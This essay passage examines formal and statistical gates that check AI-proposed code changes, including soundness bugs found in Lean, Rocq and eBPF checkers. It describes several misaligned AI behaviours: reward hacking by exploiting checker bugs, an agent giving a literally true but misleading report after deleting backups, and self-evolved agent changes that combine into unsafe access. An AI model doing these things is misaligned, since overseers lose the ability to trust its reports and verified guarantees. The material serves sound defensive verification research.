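### Who writes the specification, and what people still have to read

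The AI that proposes a change should not decide what the change must satisfy. It can help draft the specification, as models did in the Signal project, if people review and approve the result.

The existing program can sometimes serve as the specification, as it does for compiler optimisations. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) has agents write faster versions of programs together with proofs that they are equivalent to the old ones. Any bugs in the old program will then also be in the new one.

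When there is a separate specification, people still need to read the theorem, the axioms and every definition that the theorem uses. Suppose the theorem for the retry rule is:

`for every h, allowed(delay(h))`

If another part of the file defines `allowed(d)` as `true`, this theorem holds for any rule, however sensible it looks. *QEDIA* (2026), a system for verifying quantum programs, therefore checks the definitions too when it reviews whether a theorem expresses the intended statement. A language model does this review, so it can overlook the same things as the model that wrote the file. Lean can confirm only that the theorem has the form the task prescribed.

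Someone must also check that the definitions describe the program that will run. *AutoAssumption* (2026), which uses AI to search for new algorithms, requires each definition in the Lean file to correspond to a named part of the code. If a definition describes what a paper says about the algorithm instead of what the code does, the theorem may be true while the code is wrong.

In the Signal project, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. This is about 0.4% of the 6.5 million lines of proof, but reading them at 200 lines an hour would still take 130 hours. They also contain assumptions about the basic cryptographic operations, which the project didn't verify.

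This may be too much work for a single program, but a gate can use the same specification for hundreds of changes. People need to reread it only when someone wants to change the specification, a definition or an axiom.

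## Which properties can the check guarantee, and which can it not?

A specification can be reused for hundreds of changes, but someone must first be able to write it. "The delay is never negative" takes one line, whereas there is no accepted formula for "the agent is honest". Many useful requirements fall between these two in difficulty, and what a checker has to prove depends on the kind of requirement.

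### Five kinds of property

Computer scientists use *safety property* narrowly to mean a requirement that something bad never happens. A program that breaks such a requirement does so at a definite moment, such as when the retry rule returns −8. A checker usually proves a safety property with an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step.

A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that every failed job eventually either succeeds or produces an error report. Watching the program for any finite time cannot reveal a violation, because the report might still come. The usual way to prove such a property is to find a whole number that never drops below zero and gets smaller with every step until the good thing happens. In a loop that gives up after five attempts, this is the number of attempts remaining. A loop that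 repeats until the server answers contains no such number, so the proof has to rest on the assumption that the server will eventually answer.

A requirement that something happen "eventually" is also weak, because any finite delay satisfies it. Adding a deadline makes it a safety property, because the program has definitely violated it if the deadline passes before the event happens. The eBPF verifier proves neither version for the jobs a scheduler manages.

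Secrecy concerns pairs of runs. Suppose an AI proposes this rule for a bank's retry delays:

`delay = if balance > 1000 then 10 else 20`

Both delays lie between 0 and 59, so the rule satisfies the earlier specification. But anyone who can observe the delay learns whether the customer has more than 1,000 in the account. A single run doesn't reveal the leak, because a delay of 10 is unremarkable by itself. A checker can put two copies of the rule into one formula and use a solver to look for two balances that lead to different delays. Here it could find 1,500 and 500. Type rules like those behind the `Classified` wrapper take less computation to check, but they would treat the result as secret even if the rule returned 10 in both cases and so revealed nothing.

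To prove a resource bound, the checker can add a counter to the program and find an invariant for it. Checking that the new code is equivalent to the old version works the same way as checking a compiler optimisation.

| Kind of property | Formal example | Usual technique |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | `for every h: 0 <= delay(h) && delay(h) <= 59` | Ranges, invariants, SMT solver |
| Liveness | `always (failed(j) implies eventually closed(j))` | A whole number that falls with every step |
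| Secrecy | `for all b1, b2: delay(h, b1) == delay(h, b2)` | Type rules, or two copies in one formula |
| Resource bound | `steps(n) <= 3 * n + 2` | A step counter with an invariant |
| Equivalence | `for every h: new(h) == old(h)` | Solver search for an input that separates the versions |

### Where the proof ends

A checker verifies only what the specification states. If a specification caps each payment at 100 euros but not the total, an AI can write a tool that splits a 5,000-euro bill into 50 payments, and the tool will pass. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, says his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further faults in the verified code. Wilson's company sells testing, so he has an interest in saying this, but we would expect such faults if the specification was incomplete.

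The best reply is to specify what code may do instead of listing what it may not do. A tool without the capability to make payments cannot split a bill into smaller payments, even if nobody thought of that trick. This doesn't help if the tool needs that capability, because someone then has to think of limiting the total as well.

Proofs also rely on a model of the program's environment, which may be wrong. Suppose the retry program adds ten seconds to the current time and stores the result, 14:00:10, as the time of the next attempt. If an administrator then sets the clock back by an hour, the job waits an hour and ten seconds. The proof that the delay is at most 59 seconds assumed that clocks only move forward. A programmer can avoid this fault by using a timer that only counts up. As a more general safeguard, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme on mathematical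 guarantees, proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model of the environment and report anomalies. A monitor can detect a false assumption only after events contradict it, so the program also needs a safe way to stop.

Most proofs leave out time and hardware because the program's text doesn't determine them. A program that compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch takes slightly longer when the first letters are right. For a password of eight lower-case letters, an attacker who can measure this needs at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion. A checker can prevent the leak by proving that no branch and no memory address depends on the password, which is again a property of pairs of runs. That proof assumes that the processor's timing depends only on branches and memory addresses. In 2018, researchers showed with the Spectre attacks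 that many processors leak information when they execute instructions ahead of time, so the assumption has to cover this early execution too.

Hardware can also fail. If a fault flips the bit worth 64 in a stored delay of 10, the delay becomes 74, even though no instruction in the program could have produced that value. Error-correcting memory catches most such faults, and the program can check the number again just before using it.

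The code around a neural network doesn't determine what the network has learned. Contracts and containment restrict what its answers can do, but neither shows that a retrained model gives good advice. To assess the advice, developers have to measure the model's behaviour on a sample, and the result holds only with some probability.

Properties such as "harmless" and "honest" raise a different problem, because they are hard to define formally. Suppose an agent deletes all the backups and then reports, "All current files are intact." A checker could confirm that the statement matches the file system, but the report would still mislead its reader, and no accepted formula separates misleading true statements from helpful ones. Developers can at least prove narrower properties, such as that the report lists every deletion in the log, but people must judge whether these capture enough of what they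 mean by honesty. In Ammann's plan, choosing specifications is partly a social problem, because specifications contain decisions about acceptable risk that affect people who may disagree.

### Changes that are harmless one at a time

Even a good specification can miss the combined effect of several changes if the gate applies it to each change separately. Suppose an agent sends requests to a server that can handle 3,000 a minute. Three settings determine the load: how many jobs run at once, how many tries each job makes per minute, and how many requests each try sends. The designers have set a limit for each setting, but nobody has written down the server's capacity.

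| Accepted change | Limit for this setting | Requests per minute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 × 2 × 2 = 200 |
| Jobs from 50 to 200 | 200 | 200 × 2 × 2 = 800 |
| Tries from 2 to 6 | 6 | 200 × 6 × 2 = 2,400 |
| Requests per try from 2 to 5 | 5 | 200 × 6 × 5 = 6,000 |

Every change respects its limit, and the server fails after the third. Testing the changes in pairs wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the three possible pairs produce 2,400, 2,000 and 1,500 requests. The missing specification is an invariant for the whole configuration:

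`jobs * tries * requests <= 3000`

This property holds for the original configuration. If the gate checks it on the complete system that each change would produce, the property still holds after any number of changes in any order. The gate would have accepted the first two changes and rejected the third. The designers would have needed to know the server's capacity, but not which changes the AI would propose.

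Such failures also occur in agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles bank accounts. A change to its prompt adds Bob to the group of authorised users, and a change to its memory adds the account BoA to those the group may use. Bob can reach BoA once both changes are made, but not with either one alone.

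To find real cases, Zhang and colleagues used existing methods to evolve an agent's memory, prompts, skills and tools, without any attacker. They ran each task with the original agent, with each of two changes alone, and with both together. They kept only cases in which the original agent was safe and each change alone was safe and useful. In 43 of these cases, the agent behaved unsafely with both changes. The rate ranged from 19 of 1,243 cases on one benchmark to 22 of 157 on another. They also found 18 cases in which three changes together led to a failure, although each change and each pair had been safe.

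Trying all combinations soon becomes impractical. With 100 stored items each for memory, prompts and tools, there are 1,030,000 ways to combine items of at least two kinds, and one new item adds 10,200. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a language model predict which items might interact, and check a predicted combination only when an action is about to use every item in it. This reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% and required checks on 20.1–33.6% of actions. This filter is useful but gives no guarantee for combinations the model failed to predict.

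Where code enforces the permissions, a gate can do better. Alongside the floor, its designers can write a `ceiling`, a policy equally out of the AI's reach that defines the most the agent may ever allow. The solver then searches for a request outside it:

`allowed(r) and not ceiling(r)`

If the ceiling doesn't let Bob use BoA, the solver finds this request as soon as both changes have arrived, in either order. The query doesn't help with a prompt that only makes the agent more likely to misuse a permission it already has.

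Small losses can also add up when the gate compares each version only with the one before it. If every change may lower accuracy by one percentage point, twenty changes may lower it by twenty. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the changes allowed at each step to bound how far performance on individual tasks can move from that of the first version. The bound grows with the number of accepted changes until it no longer rules anything out. The gate should therefore also compare each candidate directly with the first version.

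### Can proofs cover the physical world?

Some researchers want to prove much more than the safety of code. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people should run advanced AI only if it provably meets human requirements, and that no other path guarantees control. They believe people can model physical and social systems precisely enough to define which actions are acceptable. For example, a machine that makes DNA would run only if someone supplied a proof that the result was safe. Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides the task into three parts: a *world model*, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The guarantee may only limit the probability of harm, and it is always relative to the world model.

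Critics object that nobody can build the necessary models. To prove a new DNA sequence harmless, one would have to predict what it does inside a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple bacterial cell. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells, and harm may take years to appear. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the demand to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. The gaps in biology seem more serious, since new physical theories have usually left everyday predictions almost unchanged.

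Supporters reply that formal methods have been rare because proofs were expensive, and that AI is making them cheap. There is some evidence for this in an Inc. Russia report that one AI tool verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar project had earlier taken three specialists five months. Supporters also argue that tests are inadequate against an AI or a person looking for untested cases. Both points are reasonable, but cheaper proofs don't provide the missing biological knowledge.

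A better reply is to choose a requirement that can be proved with less knowledge of the world. For example, the DNA machine could be required to make only sequences from an approved list. Proving this would involve the list and the program but no model of the human body. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine would reject many harmless sequences.

Most of this dispute doesn't concern a gate on code, but the critics' objections do apply whenever the gate's specification mentions something outside the program, such as a room's temperature or a patient's health. For example, a gate can prove that a program controlling a heater never sets the target above 25 degrees, and no discovery in physics or biology would affect that proof. Whether the room stays below 25 degrees also depends on the sensor, the heater and the weather, so the objections apply to any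 claim about the room.

The two sides hold similar views on software itself. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety. That also seems right for a gate, because it can remove some ways an AI's code might cause harm, but the AI may still misuse permitted actions.

Safeguarded AI, the largest programme built on these ideas, has moved towards software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started it in 2024, hoping to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had cancelled the phase in which a dedicated team would have developed machine learning for this purpose. It would probably have selected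 none of the applicants, and it expected ordinary AI progress to provide many of the necessary abilities soon.

By May 2026, ARIA had moved the £18 million for that phase to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, the programme's director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, though it still includes physical systems such as energy grids. It is due to end in late 2027, and according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, its latest call for proposals was open from 4 September to 31 October 2026. The shift to cybersecurity puts the early effort into a field where the objects of proof, programs and circuits, already have precise definitions, but it doesn't show that proofs about the physical world are impossible.

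### Guarantees in probability

Developers usually have to measure whether a change makes an agent better at its work. When an AI proposes many changes, useless ones can pass these tests by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless change, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 independent useless changes will pass.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the risk for the whole series. The developers choose a total, for example 5%, and the gate gives each attempt a share of it. Attempt number k gets

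`5% / (k * (k + 1))`

The shares are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and they add up to at most 5% no matter how many there are. The chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is therefore at most 5%. The agent may use earlier results to choose its next proposal, but each test needs fresh random tasks that the agent could not prepare for.

Developers also like to look at results while a test is running and stop when the results seem good enough. With an ordinary test, this increases the chance of a false success. An *anytime-valid* test limits that chance no matter when they stop. One version works like a series of bets, with a starting stake of 1. The old and new agents attempt the same tasks. The gate multiplies the stake by 1.5 when only the new agent succeeds, by 0.5 when only the old one does, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the new agent is no better, the stake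 doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

The gate can therefore accept the first proposed change once the stake reaches 40, which takes at least ten wins. For the tenth proposal, the permitted error is 0.045%, so the stake must reach 2,200, which takes at least 19 wins.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies such a test to an agent's changes to its own harness. The language model stays frozen. The agent can propose a new step budget, new strategy advice or an earlier point at which it must start editing code. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates

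`lower limit of the gain - sensitivity * shift`

The lower limit on the gain comes from the anytime-valid test, run at an error level that shrinks with each proposal. The second part, sensitivity times shift, is a safety margin, because an accepted change may alter the situations the agent later faces. "Shift" measures how much the change alters the distribution of rewards, and "sensitivity" is a number the developers choose. Suppose the lower limit is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shift is 0.2 and the sensitivity is 0.1. The result is 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the gate accepts the change. If the shift were 0.5, the result would be −0.02 and the gate would reject the change.

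The gate accepts any change whose result is no more than a chosen tolerance below zero. With a tolerance of 0.02, it would accept the second change too, and a series of slightly harmful changes could pass. Each accepted change produces a *certificate*, a record of the decision and the share of the error budget that the change used. Unlike a proof certificate, it doesn't let anyone derive the result from the code. Sengupta doesn't claim to have proved the whole method correct. The statistical tools are sound under their assumptions, but an agent that influences its own test conditions may violate those assumptions.

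The experiment provides little evidence of how well the gate works. Sengupta tested the system on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench's bug reports. In the run that used this gate alone, the gate accepted no changes. The agent solved 36 tasks in that run, compared with 29 in a control run of the same configuration. The full system solved 34, but Sengupta had switched this gate off because one round took about 90 minutes. The full system's five-task advantage over the control is smaller than the seven-task difference between the two runs of the same configuration, so it could be due to chance.

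Wu and colleagues provide better evidence that a gate of this kind can prevent false acceptances. In 2,000 simulated series of 40 rounds each, a gate that relied on a quick comparison accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the series. Their gate accepted none, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler gate, which allowed a 5% error for each change separately, did equally well with fewer comparisons than theirs. In other simulations, dividing the total allowed error among the changes reduced false acceptances, but almost all the additional changes it stopped were useless rather than harmful, and it also missed more improvements.

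Confirming a small gain takes many tasks. With a simple test that Wu and colleagues describe, about 2,000 tasks are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a gain of ten percentage points on the first attempt. The same chance of confirming a one-point gain requires about 203,000. More efficient tests exist, but the number of tasks needed still rises steeply as the gain gets smaller.

Cai and colleagues show that a cautious gate can also end up rejecting every change. Suppose it allows scores on tasks the agent already handles to shift by an average of 0.05, and treats the whole shift as a possible loss. If the agent fails 40% of the time, this could lower its overall score by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, so improvements on failed tasks must add more than 0.03. If the agent fails only 4% of the time, the possible loss is 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048, but fixing every failure would add only 0.04. The gate then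 cannot accept any change unless it measures the candidate's actual losses.

Similar tests can check changes to model weights. In *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), developers declare which inputs an update is supposed to affect, such as questions about refunds. They then run the old and new models on real traffic and count how often the answers to other inputs differ, which doesn't require anyone to judge which answer is right. If 1,000 of these other inputs show no difference, the paper's formula gives 95% confidence that the update affects less than about 1% of all such inputs. This holds only if the inputs are a random sample of the traffic and the developers didn't use them to train or select the update.

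All these tests can miss rare disasters. Suppose a change raises an agent's success rate from 70% to 75% but makes it delete a customer's database once in 100,000 tasks. The change should pass a test of average success because the average improves. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends combining tests on held-out tasks with safety invariants, a way to restore the old version, and *canary deployment*, in which a change first runs on a small share of real work. But a canary trial of 10,000 tasks would miss the deletion about 90% of the time. If the tool has no capability to delete databases, a type checker can rule out the deletion before the first task.

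## How far can the checker itself be trusted?

A type checker can rule out the deletion only if it has no bug that lets the deletion through. Like other programs, checkers can have bugs, and how much those bugs matter depends on who writes the code being checked.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts one in a million faulty drafts. Programmers who submit 1,000 faulty drafts a year have about a 0.1% chance of getting one through that year, so the bug could go unnoticed for decades. An AI that submits a million a year has a 63% chance. These probabilities apply if the author hits the bug only by accident. They are higher for an author who can read the checker's source code or learn from its error messages.

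If developers train an AI by rewarding it for every proof that the checker accepts, it can learn to exploit a bug in the checker without intending to, which is a form of reward hacking. Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let a proof-search command report success for a theorem that Lean had never fully checked. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends the strictest available checks whenever a checker's verdict serves as a reward.

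### Thirteen bugs in a certificate checker

The checker in BCF, which examines proofs for eBPF programs that the Linux verifier cannot judge by itself, is small and has a single job. Cai and colleagues, the Rutgers University group that built its replacement, Keel, sort its 13 bugs as follows:

| Kind of bug | Number | Example | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked steps | 1 | The checker accepts a conclusion without examining it | A false proof passes |
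| Unsound rules | 6 | A rule about products ignores overflow | A false proof passes |
| Missing checks on inputs | 4 | A rule for true-or-false statements also accepts numbers | A meaningless conclusion, or a crash |
| Memory errors | 2 | A search writes past the end of its array | A crash, or worse without the compiler's stack protection |

The unchecked steps show why ordinary use is a poor test of a checker. In BCF's evaluation, the checker did not check 7.2% of the proof steps it received. Even the 33-step proof for the 800-byte buffer contains one such step. Because the solver's steps were correct, safe programs loaded as expected, with no sign that a check was missing.

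The rule about products is true for ordinary whole numbers, where multiplying two numbers by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger. But an 8-bit signed number cannot exceed 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, and the order can change. The first draft of the retry rule also failed because of wrap-around.

A single false equation is enough to defeat the checker, because any statement follows from a contradiction. A certificate that contains a contradiction can "refute" every formula, including one that describes a real memory error. When Cai and colleagues submitted forged certificates to a Linux kernel with BCF's checker, the kernel loaded the programs.

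Some of the bugs are less serious. A rule that accepts a number where it needs a statement can produce nonsense such as "not 3, or 3", but the checker's other rules can't turn this into a false proof. Cai and colleagues still count it as a bug because someone might later add a rule that can.

They found the bugs in several ways. They discovered the bug in the product rule when they couldn't prove the rule. They also used AI tools to compare BCF's code with the new specification. *Fuzzing*, or running a program on large numbers of altered or random inputs, found five of the bugs, including two that no other method had found.

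### The eBPF verifier

The main eBPF verifier is older and larger than BCF's checker, and many more people have examined it. Security researcher Manfred Paul showed at the 2020 Pwn2Own hacking contest that an error in the verifier's ranges for 32-bit numbers let an ordinary user gain administrator rights. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) cites further repairs to the range calculations from 2024 and 2025. In one case, the verifier had derived contradictory bounds for the same number.

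Linux developers now use a tool called Agni to check these calculations. It translates the verifier's C code into formulas, and a solver looks for a value that a computed range wrongly leaves out. Cai and colleagues report that Agni is part of the verifier's regular automated tests, but it covers only the range analysis. Fuzzers can test the rest, but according to *BeePL* (2025), they mostly find simple memory errors because random programs rarely trigger the verifier's more complex reasoning.

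The verifier can also accept a harmful program without miscalculating anything. *Heimdall* (2026) describes nine kinds of faulty program that it accepts. With Claude Opus 4.6, the Heimdall system found nine bugs in existing eBPF programs, and developers have acknowledged and fixed eight of them. The worst bug exposed about 4 KB of kernel memory for each file name the program processed. The verifier had confirmed that the program copied data into a large enough space, but it doesn't track where the original text ends.

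### Soundness bugs in Lean, Rocq and Dafny

Lean uses a small program called a *proof kernel* (unrelated to the Linux kernel) to check finished proofs in a very simple language, which reduces the amount of code that people must trust. If a search command or an AI produces a bad proof, the kernel should reject it. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a soundness bug in such a kernel as one that lets it certify the statement "False", and therefore any other statement.

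During the whole release history of Lean 3, the previous major version, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel, according to *Lean4Lean* (2024). Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least five in Lean 4, four in the kernel and one in the software it runs on. AI had played a part in all five:

- Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports.
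- Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account, which says that the proof relied on a kernel bug and that they pushed a fix an hour after receiving a minimal example.
- Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the other three, which he had found with the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that all three need a deliberately constructed input and don't arise from ordinary source code.

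The comparison with Lean 3 isn't entirely fair, because Lean 4 has a different kernel and far more people now have a reason to attack it. But the five bugs fit the argument about search. People found them when they used AI to look for invalid proofs, after years of use by people who wanted valid proofs had failed to expose them.

Rocq, formerly called Coq, had similar problems that summer. In Rocq, a proof is a kind of program, and it is valid only if that program always finishes. Otherwise someone could "prove" anything with a program that calls itself forever and never produces a proof. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint*, CERT CVE's *CVE-2026-72705* and OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describe three separate faults in the component that checks whether these programs finish.

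Another fault concerns the rules that prevent a type from containing itself. After a developer switched them off for one part of a project, Rocq could report that they were back on while its kernel still did not enforce them, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) records that the Linux distribution Fedora closed this case in October 2026 with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

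Dafny has no small proof kernel to recheck its results, so users have to trust its translation of programs into formulas and the solver. They also have to trust its compiler. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that several research groups have fuzzed both the verifier and the compiler, and calls bugs in the compiler's output "particularly insidious". Neither the proof nor a review of the Dafny code would reveal such a bug. SEVerA and the verified version of PocketFlow both run code that this compiler produced.

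Other established tools have had similar problems. The same paper reports that fuzzing led to 50 repairs in Frama-C, which analyses C programs. Fuzzing also exposed soundness bugs in commercial equivalence checkers, which companies use to approve hardware designs.

### A small kernel and a second checker

Even a small proof kernel relies on the software around it. One of Selsam's three bugs was in Lean's runtime, the support code that manages memory for every Lean program, including the kernel. Lean 4.34.0 requires a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, because errors in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

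Proof authors can also enlarge the trusted base. Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code and accepts the result, so the proof depends on the whole compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that the security company Trail of Bits made with this command in September 2026. Lean lists the additional axiom that such a proof uses, so a gate that checks this list can reject the proof.

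For proofs from untrusted authors, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. It allows only standard axioms and checks an exported copy of the proof, away from any code that the author supplied. But comparator by itself still relies on Lean's own kernel. A gate can add an independent checker, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust, or lean4lean, which is written in Lean. The release notes show how much these would have helped with the five bugs:

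| Fault | Fixed in | Effect on other checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Code running alongside the kernel can mislead it | 4.32.1 | comparator wasn't affected |
| The kernel skips a check on certain data types | 4.32.2 | comparator was affected; nanoda wasn't, but had an unrelated bug |
| The answer to a query depends on earlier queries | 4.34.0 | nanoda caught the known false proofs |
| A test answers "no" when it should reject the input | 4.34.0 | nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean probably doesn't have the bug |
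| A counter in the runtime overflows | 4.34.0 | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime weren't affected |

No additional checker was clearly enough by itself. nanoda missed one fault, and lean4lean presumably uses Lean's runtime, so it may have been exposed to another fault. It would have been much harder to get an invalid proof past a gate that required both to agree with the official kernel.

Even then, a capable author can look for a bug in each checker. Kumar demonstrated this with a proof that exploited both his bug in Lean's kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports. nanoda's developers had only just fixed their bug, so users with an older version were still vulnerable. Independent checkers also share the logical theory behind the proofs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a Lean certificate is worth something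 only if that theory is free of contradictions, and a second implementation cannot test this.

A second checker helps only if someone runs it. Rocq has a command that lists a proof's assumptions, and it also has a separate checker called coqchk. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* describes how the command can report that a false proof has no assumptions, even though coqchk rejects the proof. Rocq's developers list this as an unfixed bug and rate the risk as moderate for people who don't use coqchk.

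### Keel, a checker with its own proof

Cai and colleagues chose to prove the checker itself correct. Keel accepts certificates in the same format as BCF's checker and connects to the Linux verifier at the same points.

They first wrote the checker as a Lean program, which serves as the specification for the code that runs in the Linux kernel. This program doesn't have to deal with memory addresses or failed allocations, so its logic is easier to reason about. Their main theorem states that if it accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. The proof uses this invariant:

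`every conclusion so far follows from the formula`

The invariant guarantees that every conclusion follows from the formula. It is true at the start because there are no conclusions yet, and Cai and colleagues proved that applying any of the 50 rules keeps it true. A certificate must end with the conclusion "false", so "false" follows from the formula, which means no values can satisfy the formula.

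One of the 50 rules applies identities from a table, such as "`x > y` means the same as `y < x`". Each of the table's 164 entries needs its own proof, and this is where the faulty product rule failed. Keel's version of the rule also requires enough bits to hold the full product.

The Linux kernel cannot run Lean programs, because they need Lean's runtime. Cai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version of the checker in a small subset of C whose meaning they had defined in Lean. They then proved that the C code *refines* the specification, meaning it accepts a certificate only if the Lean program does. The C code may reject certificates that the Lean program accepts, for example when the kernel runs out of memory. The proof covers every possible result of a memory request. It also shows that the C code never accesses memory outside its own data and always frees the memory it allocates.

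Keel starts with a time budget and a memory budget, both proportional to the size of the input, so that no certificate can make it run for hours. Before a loop of `k` rounds, it subtracts `k` from the time budget, and it rejects the certificate if too little is left. The total time therefore never exceeds a fixed multiple of the input's length. The proof of this bound doesn't depend on how well Keel's data structures perform, because every step of even the slowest search counts against the time budget.

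Keel and BCF's checker both accepted 1,522 of the 1,891 certificates from BCF's evaluation. Keel also accepted 16 valid certificates that BCF's checker had wrongly rejected. None ran out of budget. Cai and colleagues also ran both checkers on about 64 million altered certificates, and Keel never crashed, hung or leaked memory. Such tests are useful even for a verified program because they run the compiled code, whereas the proof assumes that the compiler worked correctly. The 64 million attempts took four 30-minute sessions, which suggests how quickly an automated author could search for a bug.

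Inside the kernel, Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall as BCF's unverified checker, and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4% of certificates. Keel stores each expression once, so it can check whether two expressions are equal by comparing their positions, while BCF's checker often has to compare them piece by piece. Keel uses more memory, 13 KB instead of 10 KB for a typical certificate. Programs take about as long to load with either checker, because checking the certificate is a small part of loading.

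The main effort went into the proofs. The Lean checker, its soundness proof and the proofs about the C code come to more than 85,000 lines, or about 13 for each line of C. That is close to the ratio in the SymCrypt project.

### What remains trusted

Keel's guarantee still depends on these components:

- The part of the eBPF verifier that writes the formula. If it describes the program wrongly, Keel may correctly refute a formula that has nothing to do with the real danger.
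- The definitions of fixed-width arithmetic, of the C subset and of the kernel functions that Keel calls.
- The 268-line program that turns the verified code into ordinary C text.
- The C compiler, and the hardware that runs its output.
- Lean, which checked all the proofs.

Cai and colleagues don't mention Lean in their list, but a soundness bug in Lean's kernel could hide a gap in Keel's proofs. AI tools helped write those proofs, so the concern about capable authors applies here too. Running nanoda or another independent checker on the finished proofs would reduce this risk.

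Safe loading depends on more than Keel. An error in the verifier's own ranges can let an unsafe program through before Keel is involved. After the check, another component translates the bytecode into the processor's instructions, and Keel's proof doesn't cover that translation either.

### Isolation around and beneath the checker

A gate can run the checker in a separate process, so that the submitted code cannot interfere with it. This would have been enough to stop Hulin's bug, which works only if malicious code runs in the same process as the kernel. A separate process doesn't help if the exported proof itself triggers a bug, as with Kumar's.

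Isolation can also restrict a program after the gate has accepted it. Zheng and colleagues' study of eBPF rejections cites two projects that isolate kernel programs this way. One of them, SafeBPF, uses hardware support to separate an eBPF program from the rest of the kernel. If a verifier bug lets a bad memory access through, the isolation should still block it.

kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a bug hunt in lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The hunt found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct, and a way to make the program fail that no specification ruled out. A sandbox would keep a compromised lean-zip away from other files and the network, though it wouldn't fix either fault.

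The sandbox then becomes part of the trusted base, and it cannot check whether a permitted result is correct. If a faulty checker accepted the first draft of the retry rule, the draft could return −8 without touching anything outside its sandbox. The program that calls the rule can catch this with one more line that replaces any delay outside 0 to 59 with ten seconds.

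## Can a system be allowed to change its own checker?

An AI may have good reasons to propose a new checker for the gate on its own changes. The eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs, for example, and Lean's developers had to fix at least five soundness bugs within two months. But a new checker also decides which later changes pass, so a faulty one can let through every bad change that comes after it. That makes it more dangerous than a fault in an ordinary change, such as a retry rule that delays some jobs.

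### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful, and it can replace even the part of itself that searches for proofs. The machine described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) starts with two programs. One does the actual work, such as controlling a robot, and need not do it well. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite and a proof that the rewrite is useful.

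The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial code, its environment and the cost of each action. The axioms also contain a *utility function*, a formula for what the machine should achieve, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved this condition:

`utility(rewrite now) > utility(keep searching)`

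The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected reward from 100 to 110 but also delete the proof searcher. If the searcher were expected to find a rewrite worth 130 tomorrow, the machine would wait. The condition therefore also covers each rewrite's effect on all later ones.

The machine doesn't always have to calculate these values. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the moment it takes to install the faster code, whatever the exact reward.

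The condition is one reason the Gödel machine has remained a theoretical design. For a coding agent, the axioms would have to describe the language model and its future tasks well enough to compare expected rewards.

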